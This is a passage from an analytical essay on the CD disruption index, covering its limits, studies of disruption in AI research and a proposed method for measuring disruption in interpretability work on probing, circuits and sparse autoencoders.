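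The country ranking is strong evidence against using the index to compare national innovation, but it does not show that the index fails everywhere. Comparing two papers in the same field, with similar reference lists and good records, avoids many of the problems that arise when comparing Iraq with China.

### How much the displacement reading answers

Lin and colleagues had already proposed interpreting the score more narrowly, as a measure of whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. Two of them, Lin and Wu, also co-wrote the study that Larrègue and Gingras criticise.

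Reading disruption as the displacement of a particular reference answers the complaint that the concept is too vague, because a reader can name the two papers and check the claim. On this reading, a great paper need not score high. Ketterle's experiment had no rival answer to displace, so its low score does not count against it.

It helps only partly with the country ranking, which counts every paper with a positive score equally. Take a paper with two type F citations and one of type B, whose references have 1,000 other citations. It scores 1/1,003, or about 0.001, so it has displaced almost nothing, yet it counts for as much as Watson and Crick's paper on DNA. A ranking by the size of the scores might look quite different. But Lin and colleagues recommend using the sign to compare groups of papers, because this reduces the influence of the length of reference lists. Huang and Xie's results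 make that advice doubtful, since the average score changes sign as reference lists grow.

The displacement reading does not answer the central objection, that a change in citations need not be a change in ideas. Lin and colleagues say that high-scoring papers give newer answers to the same question. This fits some of their examples, such as the double helix, but fits others badly. Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computability scores 0.71 and has Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems as its top reference, but Gödel's theorems are still true. The 1983 paper on simulated annealing, a method of finding good solutions to complicated problems, scores 0.29. Its top reference is the 1953 paper that introduced the Metropolis algorithm. Simulated annealing uses that algorithm at every step, so later authors stopped citing a method that they were still using.

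Lin and colleagues found that 52% of 49,077 highly cited papers with scores above 0.2 share a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% of random pairs. But papers mostly cite work in their own field, so random pairs are a weak baseline. The evidence would support the claim only if high-scoring papers shared a field with their most-cited reference more often than low-scoring papers do.

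Lin and colleagues also argue that missing citations seldom come from ignorance, because researchers learn to find and cite the original source. Their example is a 1998 paper by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz on "small-world" networks, in which a few steps connect any two members. It scores 0.53, and its top reference is Stanley Milgram's 1967 study of the same phenomenon among people. Experts told them that the paper deserved its high score because it had turned an observation about society into mathematics that applied to many kinds of network. This explanation is convincing, but it covers only one paper and relies on experts having read it.

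## What has the index shown about AI research?

Studies differ on whether AI research has become more or less disruptive, probably largely because they cover different papers and years and use different indices. Huang's analysis of ICLR submissions, which gives the most detail on individual papers, also shows how badly the CD index can perform on an incomplete citation network.

### A citation graph of one conference

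Huang studied 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, including rejected ones. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, so Huang could ask whether reviewers recognise the papers that later change the direction of research.

To find out which papers cite which, Huang looked up each title in Semantic Scholar, a free database that covers preprints well. Huang accepted a match only if its title was very similar and its date was within two years of the submission. This matched 27,843 papers, or 77%. The match rate fell from 99% for 2017 to 71% for 2025, and most of the unmatched papers are recent or rejected ones that never appeared as preprints. Huang then downloaded the reference lists and kept only references to other papers in the collection.

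That last step removes most of the network. The papers that introduced the Transformer and BERT appeared at other conferences, so neither is in the graph. If a paper improves on BERT and every later paper cites both, the later papers all count as type F because their citations to BERT are missing from the graph.

The graph omits many citations. For a separate analysis, Huang collected citations from any source to 7,332 of the papers, most of which the study had classed as redirecting research. These papers received 792,018 citations within three years, an average of 108 each. Only about 2% of all the submissions have at least 33 citations inside the graph.

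### Why the scores bunch near 0 and 1

Only 35% of the papers have a CD score, because Huang treats the index as undefined for papers that no other submission cites. The usual formula would give many of these papers a score of zero. Huang's scores cluster near 0 and 1.

The boundary of the graph would produce this pattern. If five submissions cite a focal paper whose own references all lie outside the collection, the focal paper has no predecessors in the graph and scores 5/5 = 1, like a record with no references. If the focal paper also cited a well-known ICLR paper that 300 other submissions cite, its score would drop to 5/305, or 0.016, even if none of the five cited the ICLR paper.

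Papers from 2017 are especially likely to score 1 because the collection contains no earlier papers for them to cite. Average CD scores would probably fall over the following years as papers had more earlier work in the collection to cite, regardless of how AI research changed. Huang doesn't report yearly CD averages.

Missing citations affect recent papers most. Of the 27 papers that won ICLR's outstanding paper award between 2021 and 2025, only 14 have a CD score, while 24 have a score on EDM, the embedding measure that compares a paper's past and future vectors. Only one of the eight winners from 2024 and 2025 has a CD score. The collection ends with the 2025 submissions, so it contains no later submissions that could cite that year's winners.

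### Testing a disruption measure with citation counts

Huang's main test is how well each measure picks out the 739 papers with the most citations from other submissions, roughly the top 2%. A smaller test uses 50 papers that a language model labelled as disruptive or consolidating. The table gives the AUC for both tests. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Highly cited papers | Papers labelled disruptive |
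|---|---|---|
| EDM | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| CD index | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| node2vec, an embedding that ignores the direction of citations | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| A language model's rating of the title and abstract | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Huang concludes that EDM is the strongest single signal. But a measure scores well on the test by finding highly cited papers, and Huang's instructions to the language model state that a widely cited paper may be consolidating. EDM also learns its vectors from the same citation links that determine which papers are in the top 2%. Its AUC of 0.83 may therefore partly reflect how often papers are cited rather than how disruptive they are.

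The comparison may also have been easier for EDM, which scores 22,302 papers. At least 9,471 of them have no citations from other submissions. None of these can be in the top 2%, and the CD index cannot score them. If Huang tested each measure on every paper it could score, EDM had thousands of easy cases that the CD index did not.

The smaller test depends less on citations but is too small to support firm conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the 50 papers twice, labelling nine disruptive in at least one run but only two in both. The prompt included each paper's CD score and citation count, with an instruction not to copy the CD score. GPT-4o mini, another language model, performed best on this test, perhaps because the two models treat similar wording in an abstract as a sign of disruption.

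### Ranks that change from run to run

Huang repeated the EDM calculation several times. Three runs that differed only in their random seed produced rankings with correlations between 0.52 and 0.61. The reported overlap implies that only about 43% of the papers in one run's top tenth were also in another's. When Huang changed how the program generated its random walks, the new rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the original ranking, between -0.18 and -0.10.

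The AUC for highly cited papers varied too. It was 0.83 in the main run, 0.72 to 0.76 in runs with different settings, and 0.59 to 0.61 in the three runs with different seeds, about the same as the CD index. Huang attributes the lowest figures to using 20 random walks per paper instead of 80, but the runs that reached 0.72 to 0.76 also used 20, so the number of walks can't fully explain the drop. EDM's lead over the CD index is therefore much less certain than the main result suggests.

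Sparse citations are probably part of the problem. To find simultaneous discoveries, Huang searched for papers from the same year with very similar future vectors, and found 482,850 pairs with no author in common. In each of the two most similar pairs, the papers were on unrelated subjects. Only 334 pairs remained after Huang required both papers to have at least three citations in the graph.

Unstable ranks also weaken the study's best-known conclusion, that peer review is almost unrelated to future disruption. The correlation between reviewers' average scores and EDM is -0.003, and accepted and rejected papers have nearly the same average EDM. Noise in a measure pushes its correlations towards zero, so reviewers might have some ability to recognise disruptive work even though the measured correlation is near zero.

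Another result is close to circular. Huang reports that after a "topic initiator" appears, its topic's share of submissions grows 7.55 times as much as the shares of comparison papers' topics. But a paper counts as a topic initiator only if its topic's share at least doubles.

The study shows very little about interpretability. It gives no disruption score for "Explainable AI Techniques", the tenth largest of its 113 topics. The closest information it gives is a list of the topics where EDM percentiles differ most from reviewers' percentiles. Explainable AI is not among the ten topics at either end, so its average difference is between -0.21 and 0.05. A topic could have a difference in that range with high scores on both measures or low scores on both.

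### Rising, falling or flat

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* reports the clearest rise in disruption. Among papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020, average scores rose sharply after 2010 for academic, industrial and mixed teams.

A second rise in disruptiveness is less certain. *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024) covers 646,100 papers published between 1950 and 2019. Wu and colleagues write in their inventory that disruptiveness fell until 2014 and then showed "startling upward trends". In the paper's abstract, that phrase describes the growing diversity of authors' institutions. The inventory's quotation replaces the subject of the sentence with "it", so the rise may have been in diversity rather than disruptiveness.

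Wu and colleagues also list several studies that found declines in disruption. Cao and Cai found a decline in AI patents over the past two decades, across nearly all subcategories. Van Zutphen found one in AI papers in a thesis. Tang and colleagues used a text-based index and found one in the content of papers by AI researchers. The student project by Lau and Lau covers only five years.

| Study | Works covered | Reported trend |
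|---|---|---|
| *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* | Conference papers, 1995–2020 | Rise after 2010 |
| Tang, Li and Yi | AI papers, 1950–2019 | Fall to 2014, then an uncertain rise |
| Van Zutphen | AI papers, 1980–2020 | Fall in the most recent years |
| Tang and colleagues, text-based | Papers by AI researchers, 1961–2023 | Fall |
| Cao and Cai | US AI patents, 1976–2020 | Fall over the past two decades |
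| Lau and Lau | Papers from four conferences, 2020–2024 | Fall in 2021, then a rise |
| Huang | ICLR submissions, 2017–2025 | Roughly flat on EDM |

Some of these results could be compatible. If disruption fell for decades and then partly recovered after 2010, a study with data from 1950 onward would mostly show a decline and one with data from 2005 onward would mostly show a rise. That doesn't explain why Van Zutphen found a fall in the latest years, when the conference papers show a rise.

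The choice of papers could explain some of that difference. Conferences publish many of the new model designs that later authors cite without citing the earlier work behind them, while a broad collection of AI papers also includes applications in medicine or engineering, whose authors may cite more conventionally. The mix of papers can also change within a study. In Lau and Lau's data, 59% of the papers come from one computer-vision conference, CVPR.

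Disruption in patents need not track disruption in papers, and even two patent studies can differ because one reports an average and the other a count. Macher and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, and Wu and colleagues describe this rebound as especially strong in information technology. If 100 of 10,000 patents are highly disruptive in one year and 200 of 40,000 in a later one, the number has doubled, but the share has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, and the average may well have fallen too.

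The newest papers are hard to compare with older ones because they have had less time to collect citations. Lau and Lau use a version of DI5 that leaves out type R papers and can give a paper a score of 1 for a single citation. Unless they counted citations over the same number of years for every paper, some of the recent rise they report could come from papers with very few citations.

Preprints could also create a false rise. If a database stores a predecessor's preprint and conference version as separate works, it may miss some shared references and count type B papers as type F. AI researchers came to rely much more on preprints during the 2010s, so this error may have grown over the same years as the reported rise. None of the studies in the table appears to have measured its effect.

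### Academic and industrial authors

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* reports that papers by purely industrial teams have an average disruption score 42% higher than papers by purely academic teams. It suggests this is because companies often introduce new neural network designs that make earlier ones outdated. Academic teams scored higher on novelty, which the study measures by how unusual the combinations of works in a paper's reference list are. In 2020, their median novelty score was 2.8 times that of industrial teams.

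The 42% figure is hard to interpret without the two averages it compares. If academic papers averaged 0.010, for example, industrial papers would average only 0.014. The study reports a p-value below 0.001, but its t-statistic of 2.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears. The main regressions adjust citation counts and novelty for team size, seniority and subfield, but they don't adjust disruption.

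A study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, also in the inventory by Wu and colleagues, seems to show the opposite. It followed 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021 and found that their work became less disruptive after they moved from universities to companies. Both findings could be true if companies hire people whose work is already unusually disruptive. For example, a researcher's average might fall from 0.05 to 0.03 after the move and still be above a university average of 0.02. Following individuals gives better evidence of what changes when someone moves than comparing teams, which only shows who publishes the more disruptive papers. However, people may also change topics when they change jobs.

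Tang, Li and Yi matched similar papers and found that those by authors from different kinds of institution were 1.75% less disruptive than those by authors from similar institutions.

High scores seem to have some connection with practical use. *Research on the Relationship between the Disruptiveness of Scientific Papers* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 680,000 AI papers and found that patents were more likely to cite the more disruptive ones, and cited them sooner. The reason may be that high-scoring AI papers often introduce methods that engineers can use directly, but the study did not examine why the patents cited them.

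### AI writing tools and reference lists

Authors increasingly use language models to find and choose references, which could change disruption scores even if the research itself stays the same. There is good evidence that models favour some papers over others, but not that they have led authors to cite famous work more often.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 real papers on one machine-learning technique and let them cite at most ten from each set. The papers were shown with false author names and dates, and without citation counts. The most-cited tenth of papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies mostly preferred the same papers. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although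 one of them made most of the selections.

This suggests that widespread use of such models could concentrate citations on fewer papers. The experiment doesn't show that the models prefer famous papers, since it hid the usual signs of fame and left out both obscure and canonical papers. The models may still have recognised some of the real titles from their training data.

Evidence from published work suggests that researchers who write with AI shift their citations away from famous papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used 2.1 million preprints to compare authors before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI writing. After the signs appeared, these authors cited works that were about 0.38 years younger and had 2.3% less citation impact, relative to authors who showed no such signs. The data end in June 2024,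 before tools that search the literature at length became common.

Some of the difference may come from who uses the tools. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, followed 71,133 authors and found that those with fewer signs of AI use than expected cited older work and reused earlier sources more often. The difference in reuse was already 3.2 percentage points before 2023 and had grown to about 8 points by 2025–2026, so earlier habits explain part of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

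*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that AI-assisted papers also cite more works, on a wider range of topics. Longer reference lists tend to lower a paper's score on the index.

The tools can also affect a score through the later papers that cite the focal paper. The invented network with 40 type F, 60 type B and 300 type R papers scores -0.05. If AI tools lead authors to add a famous predecessor to the references of ten type F papers, the score falls to (30 - 70) / 400 = -0.1. If the tools instead lead authors to replace older references with newer ones in ten type B papers, so that those papers no longer cite any predecessor, the score rises to (50 - 50) / 400 = 0.

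The only direct evidence here on disruption scores suggests a rise. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* analyses about 2 million papers, mostly biomedical, and compares papers by the same author in the same field. With an 18-month citation window, a paper consisting entirely of AI-like text would score an estimated 0.17 lower than one with none in 2021, and 0.34 higher in 2024. At the 2024 rate, 20 percentage points more AI-like text would be associated with a score about 0.07 higher. The association is also positive in computer science.

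The figure was already negative in 2021, before most scientists had such tools, which suggests that the detector also picks up differences in style or in the kind of paper. The change since then is harder to explain that way, but it could reflect new topics as well as new writing habits. The study also can't show whether the later authors who left out older references had used AI to write their own papers.

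## How would one measure disruption in interpretability research?

Most of the work of measuring disruption in interpretability research would be finding and repairing citation records. A researcher who has the full reference list of every later paper that cites a focal paper can easily sort those papers into types F and B. But interpretability researchers publish much of their best-known work on websites that citation databases cover poorly. The main sparse autoencoder papers are also too recent for a standard five-year score.

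### The 2024 study of interpretability's influence

The closest precedent is *From Insights to Actions*, in which Marius Mosbach and colleagues used Semantic Scholar to build a network of 185,384 papers, starting from two leading language-research conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Both conferences have had a submission track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, so many of the papers already had a label. For papers from elsewhere, Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier on titles and abstracts. It was only fairly good at telling all the tracks apart, with an F1 score of 0.61 (1 would mean no missed papers and no false alarms). When they tested how well it recognised interpretability papers on two further labelled sets, its accuracy was 78% and 88%. Errors of that size are tolerable when describing a whole field but too large when choosing a handful of focal papers, which someone should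 check by hand.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside interpretability, though the same was true of other tracks. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in language research, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of these outsiders, 60% said interpretability work gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability work, but not impossible. Mosbach and colleagues recruited respondents through advertisements on social media, on mailing lists and in their own networks, so the respondents may have been friendlier to interpretability than the average language researcher.

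Citations from outside the field could distort a disruption score. An outsider who needs one reference for the claim that language models encode grammar will probably cite a well-known probing paper and none of its predecessors. A specialist is more likely to cite the predecessors too. Suppose that 60 papers by outsiders and 40 by specialists cite a given paper, and that 45 of the outsiders' papers and 8 of the specialists' are of type F.

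| Citing papers | F | B | Local displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 45 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Specialists | 8 | 32 | -0.6 |
| All | 53 | 47 | 0.06 |

The overall figure is close to neutral, although the specialists treat the paper as one step in a series. A study of whether interpretability methods build on one another should therefore report the specialists' figure separately.

Anyone reusing the 2024 procedure to measure disruption would also need another round of downloads. Mosbach and colleagues collected the references and citations of their starting papers. If a later paper and a predecessor both come from outside the two conferences, the network may lack the citation between them, and the later paper would look like type F when it is type B.

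### Which papers count as interpretability

Without a conference track to rely on, a researcher might search a database by keyword. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that several search terms returned very different literatures in the Web of Science.

| Search term | Publications from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Explainable artificial intelligence | 1,963 |
| Interpretable machine learning | 960 |
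| Interpretable artificial intelligence | 64 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 23 |
| Mechanistic interpretation, with machine learning | 5 |

The broad terms return thousands of papers that have little to do with the inside of a neural network. "Mechanistic interpretability" is narrower, but it also has an older meaning in other sciences. Most results in PubMed, a medical database, concerned medicine, including work that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of brain tumours. The term also misses relevant work by people who never use it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call these two problems broadness and exclusion.

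Exclusion would affect the three methods unequally. Probing is older than the label "mechanistic", and mechanistic researchers adopted it later. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" would therefore find recent papers that use probes and miss most of the papers that developed them. It would also favour one of two communities that at first knew little of each other's work. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, language researchers complained that the mechanistic newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. If the newcomers did not know the older work, they could not cite it, so the boundary of the search affects how much continuity a study can find.

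It would be safer to start from a short list of papers that specialists agree on for each method, then follow references backwards and citations forwards. Only the listed papers would get a score, but citing papers should come from anywhere, because a closed collection creates false type F papers, as in Huang's graph of ICLR submissions.

### Merging preprints with published versions

Many interpretability papers exist as both a preprint and a conference paper, sometimes with different details. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) lists Robert Huben first in its ICLR record but Hoagy Cunningham first in its 2023 preprint, so many later papers cite it as "Cunningham et al., 2023". A program that matches papers by first author and year would treat the two versions as different works.

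Suppose 70 later papers cite a focal paper's preprint and 30 cite its conference version. If the researcher scores only the conference record, the 70 no longer count as citing the focal paper, and those that cite a predecessor become type R. Matching records by title and full author list avoids most such errors, though titles sometimes change between versions.

After merging the records, the researcher still has to choose between the preprint's reference list and the published version's. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* compares the preprint and published versions of 3,382 manuscripts. Revision tended to add references from other fields and to lower the disruption score. Some of these additions may be works that a reviewer asked for and the authors hardly used. The published list is the obvious default because most papers have a final version, but the calculation is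 worth repeating with the preprint's list. The citation window should start when the first version appeared, since people could cite the work from then on.

### Recovering missing references

Several founding papers are web articles. Chris Olah and colleagues set out the circuits programme in *Zoom In* (2020), which appeared in the online journal *Distill* and has a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps databases match records. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer Transformer. They published the paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where the AI company Anthropic publishes research.

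If a database lists such an article without its references, the article scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, like any other record with no references. In the invented network, this omission would raise the article's CD index from -0.05 to 1 and its local displacement from -0.2 to 1. A researcher who saw only the new scores might conclude that the article was as disruptive as an article can be.

A missing web article can also inflate the scores of papers that cite it, like any other missing predecessor. For example, if the database has no record of *Towards Monosemanticity*, later papers that share only that reference with a sparse autoencoder paper count as type F. This error is harder to notice because the autoencoder paper's record still has a long and plausible reference list.

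Comparing databases would reveal some missing references. When Park and colleagues compared the Web of Science with SciSciNet, 19.1% of records had references only in the Web of Science, and 1.2% had them only in SciSciNet. A comparison doesn't help if both databases skip the same websites. However, web articles on the Transformer Circuits Thread can include their bibliographies in the page's source code, in a format that reference software can read, so a researcher could restore those lists without much typing.

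Two of the usual safeguards would harm a study of interpretability research. Leibel and Bornmann kept only papers whose references all had their own database records, a rule that would remove any paper that cites an unindexed web article. Researchers also commonly keep only ordinary research articles, to avoid editorials and book reviews. Depending on how a database labels web articles, that filter could remove some of the most important papers in the field.

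### Setting the citation window

A paper from October 2023 cannot have a complete five-year score in December 2026, because nearly two years of the citation window remain. The table gives the dates for three landmark works, including Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which set out a way to analyse the components of Transformer models.

| Work | Published | Three-year window closes | Five-year window closes |
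|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | 10 March 2020 | March 2023 | March 2025 |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | 22 December 2021 | December 2024 | 22 December 2026 |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | 4 October 2023 | October 2026 | October 2028 |

Databases take time to add new papers, so a reliable count has to wait a little longer than these dates suggest.

Counting citations for three years after publication would treat all three works equally, and the newest has just reached that age. Counting every citation to date would give *Zoom In* more than twice as long to collect them as *Towards Monosemanticity*. But three years may be too short to tell whether a paper has displaced earlier work. The PageRank patent's score more than doubled between its fifth and ninth years, as later inventors stopped citing its predecessors. Interpretability moves faster than patenting, so its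 scores may settle sooner, although no one has shown that they do.

### How analytical choices changed the team-size result

A long dispute about team size shows how much the window and other choices can matter. The claim that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it comes from *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), the preprint of an influential *Nature* article. Petersen and colleagues later controlled for citations and the length of reference lists, and found that larger teams had slightly higher disruption scores.

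Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, blame the five-year window. They applied one of Petersen's models to 1.9 million papers, with windows ranging from 1 to 25 years. Larger teams scored higher with a five-year window but lower with windows longer than about ten years. A similar model gave the same reversal when they scored papers from 2005 over both five and twenty years, so differences between generations of papers can't fully explain it. They think small teams' papers take longer to win recognition.

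But changing the length of the window does not by itself reverse the result. In the unaltered data, Huang and Xie found lower average scores for larger teams at every window from 2 to 30 years. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors, larger teams scored higher at every window. Deleting references also changes which later papers count as type B or R, and Huang and Xie do not claim to have isolated a cause.

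Leibel and Bornmann used multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible version of a statistical model and looking at the full range of results. They combined different citation windows, treatments of outliers, controls for citations and references, and thresholds for how many shared references make a paper type B. Some models also compared papers by the same author. In total, they ran 320 models on papers published between 2000 and 2005.

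Larger teams had significantly lower scores in 222 of the models (69%) and significantly higher scores in 38. The definition of type B, the comparison within authors and the control for citation counts affected the estimate most. The window had less effect, and longer windows on average moved the estimate slightly in favour of large teams, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found.

Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the models they considered hard to justify, including all those with five-year windows. Of the remaining 60, 58 gave significantly lower scores to larger teams and none gave significantly higher ones. Some of this agreement comes from the selection, because they kept only models that compare papers by the same author, which tends to make larger teams look less disruptive. The effect is also tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowers the predicted score by about 5% of a standard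 deviation, whereas the most disruptive tenth of authors score at least 30% of a standard deviation above the median author.

In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply to Huang and Xie that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those with several authors fall into the bottom 5% of scores more often than those with one. This doesn't settle which group scores higher on average, because a group can be overrepresented at both extremes, as Nobel-winning papers are in the same study.

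Interpretability researchers could, with little effort, run a small multiverse analysis that computes each score under every combination of five choices: all predecessors or only those in the same lineage, the preprint's reference list or the published one, a three-year window or all citations to date, one shared reference or two for type B, and all citing papers or specialists only. This gives 32 versions of each score. If a paper's local displacement is negative in 30 of them, the result is fairly secure, but if it is negative in only 17, the sign depends on which choices the analyst makes.

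### Choosing an index

Local displacement is the most practical main measure for a field like this, because the full CD index also needs a count of type R papers. For an interpretability paper that cites BERT, this means finding every paper that cites BERT, most of which have nothing to do with interpretability. They would push the score towards zero and add almost no useful information.

Reference disruption, the average over a paper's references, might seem a good alternative because a generic reference has little effect on it. The 2026 reply to Huang and Xie identifies a serious problem with it. Let N be the number of papers that cite the focal paper, a the number that cite both it and a given reference, and b the number that cite only the reference. The score for that link is

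(N - 2a) / (N + b)

A link's score can be negative only if a is more than half of N, so the reference must have more than N/2 citations. If a focal paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 200, the lowest possible score for the link is (1,000 - 400) / 1,000 = 0.6, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the focal paper. A famous paper with many little-known references will therefore have a high average almost automatically.

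For example, Ketterle's 1995 paper on the sodium condensate has a CD index of -0.55, but the links to its references average 0.61. Its link to the earlier rubidium experiment scores -0.59, which fits the view that it consolidated that work, while its links to two older papers on trapping atoms, with about 350 and 150 citations, score 0.89 and 0.96. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative CD scores, 106 have positive averages. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives more weight to highly cited references, which should reduce the problem, but the reply doesn't test it.

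The individual link scores are still useful without averaging. To test whether one sparse autoencoder design has displaced another, a researcher can calculate the score for that pair alone and report it next to the paper's local displacement.

### The margin of error

Few interpretability papers have thousands of citations, so chance matters more than it does in studies of the whole of science. If p is the share of citing papers that are type F, local displacement is 2p - 1. For a random sample of n citing papers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

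1.96 × 2 × √(p(1 - p) / n)

If 40 of a paper's 100 citing papers are type F, its local displacement is -0.2, with a margin of 1.96 × 2 × √(0.24 / 100), or about 0.19. The plausible range is -0.39 to -0.01, from clearly consolidating to almost neutral.

| Citing papers | Type F | Local displacement | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | -0.2 | about 0.61 |
| 100 | 40 | -0.2 | about 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 400 | -0.2 | about 0.06 |

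The formula is only a rough guide for ten papers. An exact calculation gives a range of -0.76 to 0.48, so one cannot tell from ten papers whether the true figure is positive. With ten papers, the score can also take only eleven values, in steps of 0.2. Lin and colleagues required at least ten citations in their study of local displacement, partly because scores based on fewer citations are so coarse.

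Comparing two papers takes more data than scoring one. If each paper has 100 citing papers and their local displacements are -0.2 and 0, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.27, which is larger than the difference of 0.2.

Strictly speaking, a researcher who has found every paper that cites the focal paper has no sampling error. The margin of error is still a useful guide to how much the score might change as new papers appear, but it is probably too small because it treats citing papers as independent. One research group may write five papers in a year and copy the same background references from one to the next, so those five provide little more information than one would.

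### A baseline from rewired citations

A local displacement of -0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary citation habits would produce. Researchers can estimate this by scoring the paper again in randomly rewired citation networks. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) rewires a network by listing all the citations from papers of one year to papers of another, shuffling the cited papers within that list, and repeating this for every pair of years. Every paper keeps the same number of references and citations, as it does with the pairwise swaps used in the 2023 study of declining disruptiveness.

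The baseline depends heavily on which citations the program shuffles together. If it shuffles citations across all of science, type B papers nearly vanish, so the expected local displacement is close to 1. Nearly every real paper would look consolidating against that baseline, just because specialists cite the literature of their own field.

It would make more sense to shuffle only the citations between interpretability papers. Suppose a focal paper has five interpretability predecessors, and each has a 20% chance of appearing in any later interpretability paper's reference list. By chance alone, about 0.8^5 = 33% of citing papers would cite none of the five, so the expected local displacement is about -0.34. An observed score of -0.2 would then be slightly less consolidating than expected by chance, although with 100 citing papers the difference is within the margin of error.

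The shuffling procedure needs some changes for a small field. Many interpretability papers cite work from the same year, so shuffling by year could make a January paper cite one from December. Grouping papers by month would mostly prevent this, but some groups would contain only two or three citations, and shuffling them would change very little. Grouping by quarter may be a fair compromise. The program also has to reject any shuffle that gives a paper the same reference twice.

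Park and colleagues studied millions of papers and compared each with ten rewired networks. A network of a few thousand papers is small enough to rewire 1,000 times. If only 20 of the 1,000 networks give the focal paper a local displacement at least as high as in the real network, its citing papers cite fewer of its predecessors than one would expect from popularity and timing.

### The rule for the hand sorts

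Until someone builds such a dataset, sorting citing papers by hand can at least show how the count works on real papers. The sample for each focal paper in probing, circuits and sparse autoencoders is about ten papers from 2025 and 2026 that cite it and have readable reference lists. All are named so that readers can check the sorting. Different versions of the same work count as one.

Each citing paper is classified twice. In the first classification, it is type B if it cites anything in the focal paper's reference list and type F otherwise. The second applies the same rule but counts only lineage predecessors, which are earlier works that develop the same method or question. For a sparse autoencoder paper, these would include earlier work on sparse coding but not the language model being studied.

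The two results can differ widely. Suppose nine of ten citing papers share a reference with the focal paper, but six of those nine share only BERT or a dataset. Local displacement is then (1 - 9) / 10 = -0.8 when measured against all predecessors and (7 - 3) / 10 = 0.4 when measured against lineage predecessors. The difference shows how much of the apparent consolidation comes from generic references.

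Sorting citing papers by hand gives local displacement but not a full CD score, because it does not count type R papers. It also cannot estimate local displacement across all the papers citing the focal paper, because ten papers are too few and were not chosen at random. Readable papers are often long preprints with long bibliographies, which makes type B more likely. The choice of years also affects older and newer work differently. Citations from 2025 and 2026 to a 2018 probing paper come after the usual five-year window has closed and reflect what authors still choose to cite. Citations from the same years to a 2023 sparse autoencoder paper fall inside the window, when its predecessors are also still recent.

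## What would the index show for probing?

The paper that introduced linear probes under that name would probably look disruptive next to earlier work on the same question, because later papers rarely cite the two together. This would not show that probing replaced anything. Many papers now use probes and cite only a review or no source at all, so the index either misses or misclassifies them.

### From thermometers to alarms

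*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image-recognition network to predict the same classes as the network. The paper compared these probes to thermometers because they take a reading without affecting the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer measured. Later layers can't add information about the photograph, so the falling error means they rearrange it into a form a simple classifier can use. Probes also showed that in a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half, the skipped half was doing nothing useful, even though the network trained successfully.

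Language researchers used probes to look for grammar instead of image classes, and often took high accuracy as evidence that a model had learned the grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested that interpretation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word has which tag.

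Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with one hidden layer identified 97.3% of the real parts of speech, but also 92.8% of the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call the gap between the two figures selectivity, so the first probe's selectivity is 4.5 points and the linear probe's is 26.0. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

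Control tasks soon drew criticism too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations cannot contain the information a random task requires.

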